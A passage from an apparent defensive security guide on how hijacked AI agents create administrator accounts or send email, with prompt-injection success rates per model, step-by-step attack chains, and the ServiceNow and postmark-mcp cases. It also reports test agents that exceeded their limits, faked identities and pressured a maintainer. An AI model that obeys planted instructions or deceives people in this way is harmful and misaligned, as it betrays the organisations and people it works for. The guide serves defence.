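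For someone setting permissions, though, the rates are too low in one respect, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent also concealed it in its final message to the user. Admitting to having emailed an attacker doesn't unsend the email. When harmful actions were counted whether or not the agent concealed them, the rate was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for more robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

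More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack was weak and not statistically significant. CAISI, which helped analyse the data, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. That seems right, since a buyer who looks only at capability could easily choose a model several times easier to hijack than its rival.

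### Figures for the newest models

Gray Swan also collects attacks from its competitions into a fixed test, and model makers now report their results on it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's July figures for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives September results for that model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports figures from Gray Swan's public tracker for Google's newest models.

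| Model | Attacker | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, reported by Anthropic | 1 | Unspecified | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | Unspecified | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 15 | Unspecified | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, reported by OpenAI | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 15 | Unspecified | 27.0% |
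| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per attempt | Unspecified | 0.21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Unspecified | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | The same | 15 | Unspecified | 94.3% |

The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be an accident of testing. Nemotron is an open-weight model from Nvidia, so anyone can download and run it. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open-weight model on the tracker, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A team that runs such a model itself should plan for hijacks to succeed often unless it has strong evidence to the contrary.

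Small differences between the most robust models are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored 20.0% in Anthropic's report and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two makers evidently didn't run the same test in the same way. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore aren't directly comparable. Relative to Sol's score in the same maker's report, attacks succeeded a tenth as often against Opus 5 and just under a third as often against Astra. This is weak evidence that Opus 5 is the more robust of the two.

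OpenAI got its figure of 0.21% from tests with its own *GPT-Red* (2026), a model trained to find weaknesses in other models. It used the same approach to train Astra to resist attacks, so Astra may do worse against unfamiliar attacks. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, TechRepublic reports an equivalent rate of 3.77% for Sol and cautions that this is not the probability of a real breach.

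Another test in OpenAI's system card shows how much the setting matters. An agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board with instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information or approving illicit access. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, while OpenAI observed none of the specified harmful actions from Astra. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate for Sol, and neither is the 3.77% reported for the same model.

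Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, vary just as much. VentureBeat reports that attacks in a constrained coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding figure alone would badly understate the risk for a coding agent that also controls a browser or desktop.

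An agent that resists every attack in a test may still obey some planted instructions. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. But real attackers choose whatever they think will work, so the sample is not random.

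### What happens over repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, the formula gives the 63% mentioned earlier.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
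|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 92% | Almost 100% |

Independence is only an approximation, and several of the tests above show how inaccurate it can be. The table below adds figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan test of very strong attacks, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Prediction if independent |
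|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacked actions | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The formula predicts too many successes here because it applies a single average to scenarios that differ. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks give an attacker a 2% chance per attempt and the other half give no chance at all. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of the tasks, because more attempts don't help with the half that give no chance.

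Real attackers can also do better than the formula predicts. They choose the task that looks most vulnerable and change their wording after a failure. They can also rehearse by running the same model on their own account until they find text that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. A company that sees one planted issue may therefore be seeing the attacker's best attempt out of hundreds. That attempt's chance of working could be far above the model's published average, although it may work less often if the company's agent has different tools or instructions from the one used in rehearsal.

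Switching models only partly protects against attackers who rehearse their attacks. The 44 attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses can therefore refine an attack against a robust model and have a fair chance of it working on others.

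Even a low success rate therefore calls for limits on damage. Suppose a stranger opens 50 hostile issues at the invented company whose agent answers issues in public repositories. The formula gives about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds if the rate is 0.2% per attempt, and about 72% if it is 2.5%. Choosing the more robust model is clearly worthwhile, but the agent's machine has a cloud role that can manage users, so a single success could be enough to create an administrator account.

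## Trace and prevent a hijacked account creation

The invented company's agent answers issues from a build machine whose cloud role can manage users. If the agent follows instructions planted in an issue, it can give a stranger an administrator account in the company's cloud. This takes several requests, and the company could block most of them without affecting the agent's real job.

### From the planted issue to a working account

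| Step | Permission used | System that checks it | What the log shows | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue, which starts a build job | Anyone may open an issue in a public repository | Repository host | The stranger's account and the issue's text | A rule that a maintainer must start the job |
| The agent reads the issue | The token's access to issues | Repository host | Normal activity under the engineer's name | Nothing, if the agent is to answer issues |
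| The agent proposes a command that creates a cloud user | Running shell commands | Harness | The command, if the harness keeps a transcript | An agent without a shell |
| The command obtains temporary keys from the cloud | The machine's cloud role | Cloud provider | Normal activity, since other jobs do the same | A machine without a cloud role |
| The cloud creates the user | Creating users | Cloud provider | A new user, created by the shared build role | A role without this permission |
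| The cloud makes the user an administrator | Assigning roles | Cloud provider | A role assignment by the build role | A ceiling on the roles it can assign |
| The cloud issues a key or password | Issuing credentials | Cloud provider | A new credential | A role without this permission |
| The agent posts the credential in a comment | Commenting on issues | Repository host | A public comment under the engineer's name | A check for secrets in outgoing comments |
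| The stranger signs in | The new credential | Cloud provider | A sign-in from an unfamiliar address | A rule that only company devices may sign in |

None of this requires a flaw in the cloud service. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) points out that agents chain actions across systems without any one person approving each step. Here each system checks only its own step, where the credential is valid and the request is permitted.

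Some of the refusals in the last column are much more reliable than others. A maintainer may start the job without noticing the planted text, and a check for secrets may miss a password, as scanners often do. The cloud provider's refusals are the strongest because they apply regardless of what the model outputs or which tool it uses. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to assume that an agent can use every permission it has, whatever they meant it to do.

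The logs would help an investigation, but probably not quickly. The cloud's log records the build role, which every job on the machine shares, so someone has to match the times against the build records to find the job responsible. AWS marks requests that come through the MCP servers it runs for customers, which makes an agent's actions easier to find. But customers have to choose to log these requests, which AWS classes as data events, and commands run in a shell aren't marked. Microsoft says the activity logs for Graph, its interface for managing users and other company data, record agents as ordinary applications or users, so an investigator has to combine them with the sign-in logs to tell which ones were agents.

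### Three permissions that often come together

Creating an account, giving it a role and issuing its credential are separate operations, but administrators often grant permission for all three together under a label such as "manage users". Creating an account is the least dangerous of the three on its own, because an account with no role can do very little and nobody can sign in to it without a credential.

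A hijacked agent can give an attacker administrator access without creating a user. If it can assign roles, an attacker who already has an ordinary account can get it promoted to administrator. If it can reset passwords or issue keys, it could let an attacker into an existing administrator's account, and the log would show no new user. Removing only the agent's permission to create users therefore leaves the more serious routes open.

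How far these permissions can be separated depends on where the account is.

| Place | Creating an account | Giving it a role | Issuing its credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux machine | Root | Root | Root |
| PostgreSQL database | A role-creation permission | The same permission, for roles the creator administers | The same permission, for roles the creator administers |
| AWS | Its own permission | Its own permissions | Its own permissions |
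| GitHub organisation | An owner invites an existing GitHub user | An owner | The user already has a login, but a deploy key also gives access |
| ServiceNow | Writing a record in the user table | Writing a record in the role table | A password reset |

On Linux, root can do all three, so the only useful limit is not to run the agent as root. In tests by Liu and colleagues, agents ran the command that adds a Linux user. If the build machine is temporary, an account created this way disappears with the machine.

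PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has a separate permission for creating roles, its term for accounts. According to *Role Attributes*, someone with this permission cannot create or change a superuser, who bypasses nearly every check, but can change the passwords of roles they created. They don't automatically receive a new role's privileges. The documentation describes this default as a safeguard against accidents, not a security feature, because they can grant the role to themselves. Before the change described in PostgreSQL's *Restrict the privileges of CREATEROLE users*, role creators could alter any account below superuser and grant powerful built-in roles they didn't hold. Anyone relying on these limits should check which version the database runs.

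On GitHub, only an organisation's owners can invite people, according to a 2021 copy of *Permission levels for an organization*. But an attacker may be able to use a deploy key instead of an account. A deploy key is a credential that gives access to one repository and isn't tied to a user. GitHub's *Deploy keys* says that a key with write access can perform the same actions as an organisation member with admin access. An agent that can add deploy keys should therefore be marked "yes" in the inventory's account administration column, even if it can't create users.

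### Changes that a deployment system carries out later

An agent can also get an account created without having permission to manage accounts. Many companies define their cloud users and roles in files, which a deployment system reads and applies to the cloud. Suppose one of the invented company's 40 repositories contains such files. A hijacked agent could add an administrator to these files using only its permission to write code. When the deployment system next runs, perhaps the following day, it uses its own, much broader permissions to create the account.

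A hijacked agent could edit a file that causes the deployment system to create an account. Removing the build machine's cloud role would not prevent this. Requiring approval for the agent's shell commands would not prevent it either, because the agent only edits a file, as in Liu and colleagues' source-file tests. The cloud's log would list the deployment system as the account's creator, so an investigator would have to trace the change through the repository's history to find the agent.

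The best place to stop it is between the edit and the deployment. The repository host should refuse to merge a change to an access file until a person has reviewed it. Access files include:

- files that define users, roles, groups and keys;
- files that define build and deployment jobs, since a changed job could use the deployment system's credentials directly;
- the file or setting that determines who must review what.

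The agent's own approval must not count towards the review. Otherwise a hijacked agent could approve a stranger's pull request instead of writing the change itself. Deploy keys can also let someone bypass the review. GitLab warns that when a branch protection rule lists a deploy key with write access, the key's creator can push to that branch.

Reviewers sometimes miss things, especially in a long change, so the deployment system needs limits as well. AWS describes a policy that lets developers create roles for their applications only if each role has a fixed maximum set of permissions. If the company applied the same rule to its deployment system, a planted change could still create a role, but not one with full control of the cloud. The company could then block the deployment system from creating administrators and have a person create them instead.

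### Why the new account outlasts the hijack

When a company discovers a hijack, someone will probably cancel the agent's token. This stops the agent but doesn't affect the account it created, because the cloud treats that account as a separate identity with its own credential. The log records who created the account, but when the account signs in, the cloud doesn't check whether its creator still has access.

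In the earlier notation, cancelling a token *t* removes Priv(*t*) from what the attacker can use. If the agent used *t* to create an account *u*, the attacker still has Priv(*u*), which may be larger. Giving the original credential a short lifetime does little to limit this access. The invented company's build machine has temporary cloud keys that expire automatically, but a password created using those keys can work for years.

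The risk from a one-hour session ends with the session only if nothing the agent creates in that hour lasts longer. AWS allows for this in its system for giving outside suppliers temporary access. AWS's *Understanding permissions* distinguishes temporary permissions, which limit what a supplier can do during a session, from long-term permissions, which limit any roles created through that access. A company could usefully make the same distinction for an agent.

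Deploy keys are even easier to overlook, because they don't appear in a list of users. GitHub's *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy* (2024) notes that they aren't tied to any user's account and never expire, which makes them hard to track. Enterprise and organisation administrators can now restrict them by policy. On GitLab, a deploy key keeps working after its creator has been removed from the project, so even deleting the agent's account could leave the attacker with access to the code.

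Whoever responds to the hijack has to search the logs for every account, role assignment and credential that the agent created, including any that a deployment system created from the agent's changes. The response plan should also include the order in which to cancel them, because the order matters.

### Two findings in ServiceNow

ServiceNow is an application that companies use for support tickets and other internal requests. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, showed two ways to make ServiceNow's AI agents give someone administrator rights. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, but both reports are specific, and ServiceNow did not dispute the behaviour described in either.

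#### A ticket that recruited a more powerful agent

Costello published the first finding in November 2025. He set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator, one that categorised support tickets and another that could read, create and update records. He then planted an instruction in a ticket's description, using a low-privileged account that could create tickets but not read other people's.

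When the administrator asked the first agent to process that ticket, it had the second agent do what the text asked. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it. AppOmni reports that in other tests, agents assigned the admin role to a malicious user and emailed record contents to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

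The agents were confused deputies in Hardy's sense. They ran with the rights of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. Limiting them to their user's rights gave no protection, because that user was an administrator. A company could reduce this risk by having administrators use ordinary accounts to process tickets and keep their privileged accounts for work that needs them.

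ServiceNow's default settings also mattered because they put agents on the same channel into one team and let them find each other. An administrator could therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without realising it. ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended. The Hacker News reports that the company then updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. No patch is therefore coming, so customers have to check these settings themselves. AppOmni advises them to put agents with different duties in separate teams, require a person to confirm each use of a tool that changes records or sends email, and leave off a setting that overrides those confirmations.

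#### BodySnatcher

The second finding, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, was a flaw in how ServiceNow checked who was giving an instruction. The agent followed instructions that appeared to come from a legitimate user. This was not prompt injection, because no agent mistook text in a document for an instruction.

ServiceNow shipped all its customers the same secret for connecting outside programs to its AI agents. Anyone who knew the secret could impersonate any user by supplying that user's email address, without a password or second factor. An outsider could therefore pose as an administrator and direct an agent. One ready-made agent could create records in any table, so the outsider could use it to create an account.

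Costello's demonstration used the three permissions in three separate steps. The agent created a user record, then a second record that gave the user the admin role. Costello then reset the new account's password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and signed in. AppOmni says it reported the flaw on 23 October 2025 and that ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by changing the shared credentials and removing the powerful agent.

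The agent asked for confirmation before creating each record. The question went to an address the outsider didn't control, so he never saw it, but he could still approve his own request by sending a second message posing as the administrator. Confirmation protects against a hijack only if the attacker can't impersonate the person who has to answer. Costello also warns against relying on single sign-on, which makes people log in through the company's own directory. An agent with this much power could have changed the login settings too.

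GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and classes it as "execution with unnecessary privileges". That description fits the agent better than the login fault. Costello thought the two login problems carried relatively little risk without the agent, since the most he could do was send messages to support staff under someone else's name. The agent could write to any table, which turned a limited flaw into full control of the system. In January 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of the flaw.

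BodySnatcher also worked even if the company had never used that agent. An agent only had to be active in the system, not deployed to a chat channel. Companies should therefore switch off the example agents that come with a product, and add any they leave on to their inventory.

### Remove account administration and deny it explicitly

The simplest protection for the invented company is to remove the cloud role from the build machine, since the agent doesn't need it to answer issues. Most coding agents don't need such a role either.

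It is harder to be sure that the permission is gone. The agent may find another credential that restores it, or someone may later add a broad permission to fix a failed build. Two AWS controls help with this. A permissions boundary limits what one user or role can do, whatever other permissions someone attaches to it. A service control policy sets a limit for every user and role in an AWS account. A company could use such a policy to deny user creation to all of them, including any whose credentials the inventory missed, except for one designated role.

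AWS can also deny particular actions when an agent requests them through one of the MCP servers that AWS runs. AWS marks each of these requests, and a policy can deny, for example, any marked request to create a user. This is useful when a developer shares credentials with an agent, because the developer can still create users directly. But it would not have stopped the hijack traced above, where the agent used a shell and its requests were not marked. Companies that wrote such rules early should also check them, because AWS says that deny rules using the server's older action names no longer have any effect.

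### Put a ceiling on what can be passed on

Some agents and deployment systems need to create accounts or roles. A permissions boundary limits what those new accounts or roles can do. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains boundaries using an example with people, which applies equally well to an agent.

María, an administrator, wants Zhang to create users for her. She writes a permissions boundary for all new users that allows a few cloud services but denies access to a sensitive storage area and a production machine. Zhang's own permissions let him create a user only if he attaches that boundary. He forgets it at first, and AWS refuses the request until he adds it. Zhang then gives the new user a policy with full rights over accounts, but the user still can't create other users because the boundary doesn't allow it.

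For a user with a boundary, the permissions that come from the user's own policies are:

Allowed = (*P* ∩ *B*) ∖ *D*

Here *P* is what the policies grant, *B* is what the boundary allows, and *D* is what any policy explicitly denies. The new user's full rights over accounts are in *P*, but most of them are not in *B* and so have no effect.

The boundary would be useless if Zhang could loosen it, so María also forbids him to edit it or remove it from anyone. An agent needs the same two prohibitions.

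María's arrangement would still be too generous for an agent, however. So that Zhang can help people who can't sign in, she lets him reset passwords and issue keys for every existing user except herself. If the company had a second administrator, a hijacked agent with Zhang's permissions could take over that person's account, and the boundary on new users would make no difference. The agent's effective authority would be:

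Priv(*t*) ∪ *B* ∪ ⋃ Priv(*u*), taken over every existing user *u* whose credentials it can issue

To keep this small, the administrator should preferably not let the agent issue credentials at all, or should let it issue them only for accounts that carry the boundary. *B* belongs in the formula even if the agent can't do the things in *B* itself. AWS notes that Zhang can create a user with access to storage he can't open, so María is in effect trusting him with that storage.

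Some resources, such as stored secrets, have their own policies, which can give a named user access that the boundary does not list. In AWS's example, a new user named in a secret's policy can read that secret even though the boundary never mentions secrets. An explicit denial in the boundary would prevent this, so it is safer to deny account administration and access to secrets outright than to leave them off the boundary's list of allowed actions.

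### Microsoft's limits on agent identities

Microsoft Entra, the directory where Microsoft's business customers keep their user accounts, offers a special kind of account for agents, called an agent identity. Even an administrator cannot give it certain powers. According to Microsoft, an agent identity cannot be a Global Administrator, a Privileged Role Administrator or a User Administrator. It also cannot have a custom role or join a group that carries roles. Microsoft blocks some Graph permissions too, including the one that gives full control of all user accounts.

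These are good defaults because they protect companies that never considered the question, but they leave many gaps. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) tested whether an agent identity could be given 1,041 different permissions, and Entra allowed 944 of them. Compass rated six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous, and some of these could be used to assign directory roles. Compass demonstrated this by taking over an agent identity that held one of them and using it to make an ordinary account a Global Administrator. So although an agent can't hold that role, it may be able to assign it to another account.

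Blocking one permission can also leave a similar one available. Microsoft blocks agents from getting the permission to manage all applications, for instance, but Compass could assign one with a slightly different name that still allowed adding credentials to applications. Compass found no limits on the roles, including Owner, that an agent could hold over resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

In Entra, each agent identity is made from a template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, and the template holds the credential for every agent made from it. Compass found that anyone with this credential could always create more agent identities, which could inherit permissions from the template. Disabling one hijacked agent is therefore not enough if the attacker has the template's credential. Compass also found that the AI Administrator role could add credentials to templates, and Microsoft lists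 it among the roles that agents may hold. Compass doesn't report testing whether an agent with this role could add credentials, but it would be prudent not to give an agent the role.

Microsoft's limits have also failed outright once. A role for managing agent identities also let its holder take over other programs' identities, including privileged ones. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how this differed from the documented scope. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026) reports that Silverfort disclosed the flaw on 1 March and Microsoft fixed it on 9 April. A company that depends on one of these limits should try the forbidden action on a test account to see whether Entra refuses it.

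### When creating accounts is the agent's job

Some companies want an agent to set up accounts for new employees, so they can't simply remove its ability to administer accounts. Microsoft acknowledges in its guidance that there may be no suitable role for an agent that needs to change the directory, and suggests Graph permissions instead. But the permissions it blocks for agents include the obvious one, full control of user accounts.

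A better arrangement is for the agent to request accounts from a separate provisioning service, a small ordinary program that holds the permission to create them. The agent sends an employee number and the name of a role. The service then follows fixed rules:

1. It looks up the employee number in the personnel system and refuses if there is no such person or the person already has an account.
2. It accepts only roles from a short list, none of which can administer accounts, read secrets or change the service itself.
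3. It creates the account with a ceiling attached, so that a mistake in the list can't produce an administrator.
4. It sends the sign-in details directly to the employee, using the contact details in the personnel system. The agent never sees them.
5. It refuses after a set number of accounts in a day and alerts a person.

The service must not interpret free text, or it becomes another confused deputy. For the same reason, it shouldn't take an email address from the agent. Otherwise, an attacker could have the agent request a low-privileged account for an outsider, who could use it to read internal documents or plant further instructions. The first ServiceNow attack began from a low-privileged account.

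With these rules, the worst a hijacked agent could do is request the wrong ordinary role for a real employee, or use up the day's limit. Someone would have to correct the mistakes, but the attacker would not get an administrator account. People would still assign privileged roles, so if a company hires 60 people in a month and three need such a role, the agent can handle the other 57.

Password resets need stricter rules than new accounts, because they affect people who already have access. The service should refuse to reset the password of any privileged account, and for other accounts it should send the reset link only to the registered owner. It should also refuse to disable administrators' accounts, because a hijacked agent could otherwise lock out the people who would stop it.

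All this takes time to build and maintain. A small company that adds two people a month would do better to have someone create the accounts by hand, without the agent.

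## Trace and prevent a hijacked email

A hijacked agent needs fewer steps to send an email than to create an account. The invented company's agent has a mail tool that can read the support mailbox and send to any address, so a single call can send a private file to a stranger. An administrator can delete an unwanted account but can't reliably recall an email from someone else's mail server, so the company has to stop the message before it leaves.

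### From the planted issue to an outside inbox

Suppose the planted text leads the agent to fetch a configuration file from a private repository and email it to an outside address.

| Step | Permission used | System that checks it | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue and the agent reads it | Opening and reading issues in a public repository | Repository host | Nothing, if the agent is to answer strangers' issues |
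| The agent reads the private file | The token's access to all 40 repositories | Repository host | A token for the public repositories only |
| The agent calls the mail tool | Using the tool | Harness | A job without the tool |
| The tool signs in to the support mailbox | The mailbox credential | Mail provider | A credential that can't send |
| The provider sends the message | Sending to any address | Mail provider | A rule that limits recipients |
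| The outside server accepts it | None | The recipient's mail server | Nothing the company controls |

Even without the mail tool, an agent with root could read the tool's credential on the build machine and use it to send email directly through the provider. A credential that can't send email, or a provider rule that restricts recipients, works however the agent makes the request.

The provider's log would show a message from the support mailbox that would look like ordinary support work unless someone noticed the address. The copy in the sent folder is weaker evidence, because some mail permissions also let an agent delete messages.

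### What one message can do

The simplest harm a hijacked email can do is leak confidential content. Even a short message can do this, since a password or cloud key fits on one line. The company can replace a leaked credential, but it can't make a customer's records private again. In AppOmni's ServiceNow tests, agents leaked data this way by emailing record contents to an outside address.

A hijacked agent can also send fraudulent email from the company's real domain. Receiving mail servers check whether the sender's domain has authorised the server that sent a message, or whether the message carries the domain's digital signature. These checks help catch strangers who forge a company's address, but the agent's message passes them because the company's own mail service sent it. An attacker could use this to send customers a false invoice or a link to a fake sign-in page. If the agent has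 Microsoft's unrestricted permission to send mail, the attacker could even send the message as the chief executive, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* warns.

Blocking outside recipients doesn't stop harmful messages sent within the company. An employee may trust a payment request because it came from a colleague's address. Another agent may read a message as part of its task and follow the instructions in it, which lets the attacker use that agent's permissions too.

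### When the agent can read sign-in mail

Some of the company's own accounts, perhaps with a payment processor or a domain registrar, may use the support mailbox as their contact address. The attacker can take over such an account by requesting a password reset and having the hijacked agent pass on the emailed link. The agent doesn't need permission to send email, because it could put the link in an issue comment. Short expiry times on reset links are a poor defence, since the attacker can start the agent at any time by opening an issue.

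Emailed sign-in codes carry the same risk. If an attacker has an employee's password and the service emails a code as its second check, an agent that can read the code removes that protection. A read-only mail permission can therefore give an agent control of accounts, so every account that someone could recover through the mailbox belongs in the inventory's *R*(*t*), where *t* is the mailbox credential.

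Google and Microsoft both offer a permission that lets a program read an email's headers but not its body. The Microsoft version, in *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*, also hides the preview and attachments. Either would hide a reset link, but the subject line stays visible, and some services put the sign-in code there. An agent that answers support questions has to read the body of messages, so it can't use these permissions. The company would do better to move its own accounts to a mailbox that the agent can't read and, where it can, use sign-in methods that don't depend on email.

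### Mail that leaves without the mail tool

Many services send email as a side effect of other actions. For each connected service, the administrator should check whether the agent can choose who receives these emails and whether it can write any of the text.

| Route | Permission the agent uses | Who may receive the mail |
|---|---|---|
| Issue comment | Commenting | People following the issue, usually including the stranger who opened it |
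| Calendar invitation | Creating calendar events | Anyone the agent adds as a guest |
| Account or repository invitation | Inviting users | An address the agent supplies |
| Build notification | Changing code or build files | People the build system is set to notify |
| Automatic forwarding | Changing mailbox settings | The forwarding address |
| Cloud mail service | A cloud role that can send mail | Any address the role's policy permits |

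The issue comment is the hardest of these to remove, because commenting is the agent's job. GitHub normally emails a new comment to the person who opened the issue, so if that person is an attacker, the agent can reach their inbox without a mail tool. The email comes from GitHub's domain, which makes it less useful for impersonating the company, but it can still carry a secret. The best protection is to give the agent no access to secrets while it reads strangers' issues.

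An administrator who removes Microsoft's Mail.Send permission may leave another that allows sending through SMTP, the standard protocol for sending email. Exchange Web Services, an older interface, also has a permission that gives full access to every mailbox.

AWS's *Sending policy examples* includes a policy that lets Cognito, Amazon's sign-in service, send mail from a company's domain. An agent that can create Cognito users might then trigger mail under the company's name, even if it has no permission to send mail itself.

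Such policies can also let a different AWS account send from the domain. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Simple Email Service v2* lists creating and changing them as separate permissions. A hijacked agent with either one could authorise the attacker's AWS account, which could keep sending after the company cancelled the agent's credentials. The inventory should therefore class both permissions as account administration.

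### Three remedies for a mailbox assistant

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a hypothetical assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. Its developer chose a mail extension that can also send email. A hostile message causes the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers three remedies, one for each kind of excessive agency.

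The developer could remove the excess function by choosing an extension that can only read mail, so the model has no send tool to call. But the extension's credential may still permit sending, so this remedy alone would fail on the invented company's build machine.

Giving the extension a read-only credential closes that gap, because the mail provider rejects any request to send email with that credential, whichever program makes the request. A read-only assistant can still leak what it reads through another tool, and it can still read password reset links.

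The third remedy gives the assistant less autonomy by having a person review and send each message it writes. This suits an assistant whose work includes replying, but it depends on the person noticing a strange recipient or a paragraph that doesn't belong. An assistant that only summarises never needs to send email, so the first two remedies don't interfere with its work. OWASP also suggests limiting how fast the assistant can send, but only to reduce the damage.

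### Unwanted messages with other causes

Prompt injection is only one reason an agent's tools might send something they shouldn't, and a defence against one cause may be useless against another.

| Case | Cause | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow agents email records to an outside address | Prompt injection | A security company's test |
| OWASP's mailbox assistant | Prompt injection | Hypothetical example |
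| postmark-mcp copies outgoing mail | Malicious software | Real attack |
| Test agents pressure a software maintainer | The agents' own pursuit of their task | Real people targeted during a test |

#### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, researchers found that a package called postmark-mcp was secretly copying its users' outgoing mail. The package was an MCP server on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and it let AI agents send email through the mail service Postmark. Postmark says that it had nothing to do with the package and that its own service remained secure.

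Koi, the security company that found the problem, reports that the developer took Postmark's genuine code from GitHub and published 15 clean versions under the same name. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put a hidden recipient (BCC) on every message. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September. OSV, a public vulnerability database, had an entry for it by 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

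Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day went to the developer's server, possibly including password resets. To get that figure, it guessed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at an organisation sending 10 to 50 messages a day. Koi sells a product that screens such packages.

The agents using the package asked it to send ordinary messages, and it reported success. They had not been hijacked, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would have made no difference. Having a person approve each call wouldn't have helped either, because the hidden recipient wasn't in the call. A rule at the mail service restricting recipients could have worked if it covered hidden copies. The service would have refused every message, and the company would soon have noticed that its mail had stopped.

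The developer later deleted the package from npm, but that doesn't remove it from machines where people installed it. Postmark tells users to uninstall it, check their mail logs and consider replacing any credentials they sent by email. Teams can reduce the risk from similar packages by pinning the version they install and reviewing each update before accepting it.

#### Test agents that invented identities

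In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described agents that tried to deceive people without any planted instruction. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber security exercise. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious, the agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

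AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the makers' misuse filters. In some runs it had also misconfigured the task, so the agent wrongly concluded that it had to exceed the intended limits. A passage Willison quotes from the technical paper leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary work, but they do give a company reason to limit whom its agents can contact, even if it trusts everything the agents read.

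### What Gmail, Microsoft and Amazon can enforce

OWASP advises developers to have the system that receives a request decide whether to allow it, rather than leaving that decision to the model. For email, that system is the mail service. The table compares Gmail, Microsoft's Exchange Online and Amazon SES, a service that programs use to send mail.

| Limit | Gmail permissions | Exchange Online | Amazon SES |
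|---|---|---|---|
| Read but not send | Yes | Yes | Has no mailbox |
| Write drafts but not send | No | Yes | Has no drafts |
| Send only from chosen addresses | The user's own mailbox | Chosen mailboxes | Yes |
| Send only to chosen recipients | No | Not through these permissions | Yes |
| Send only a fixed template | No | Not through these permissions | Yes |
| Cap how much the agent sends | No | Yes, through a separate policy | Not in the agent's policy |

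#### Gmail

Google has no drafts-only permission, and the one that lets a program manage drafts also lets it send them. A company that wants a drafts-only agent on Gmail has to put a small service between the agent and the mailbox, keep the Gmail credential in that service, and give the agent only the function that saves a draft. Nylas, which sells software for connecting programs to mailboxes, likewise recommends leaving the send function out of such an agent's tools.

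#### Exchange Online

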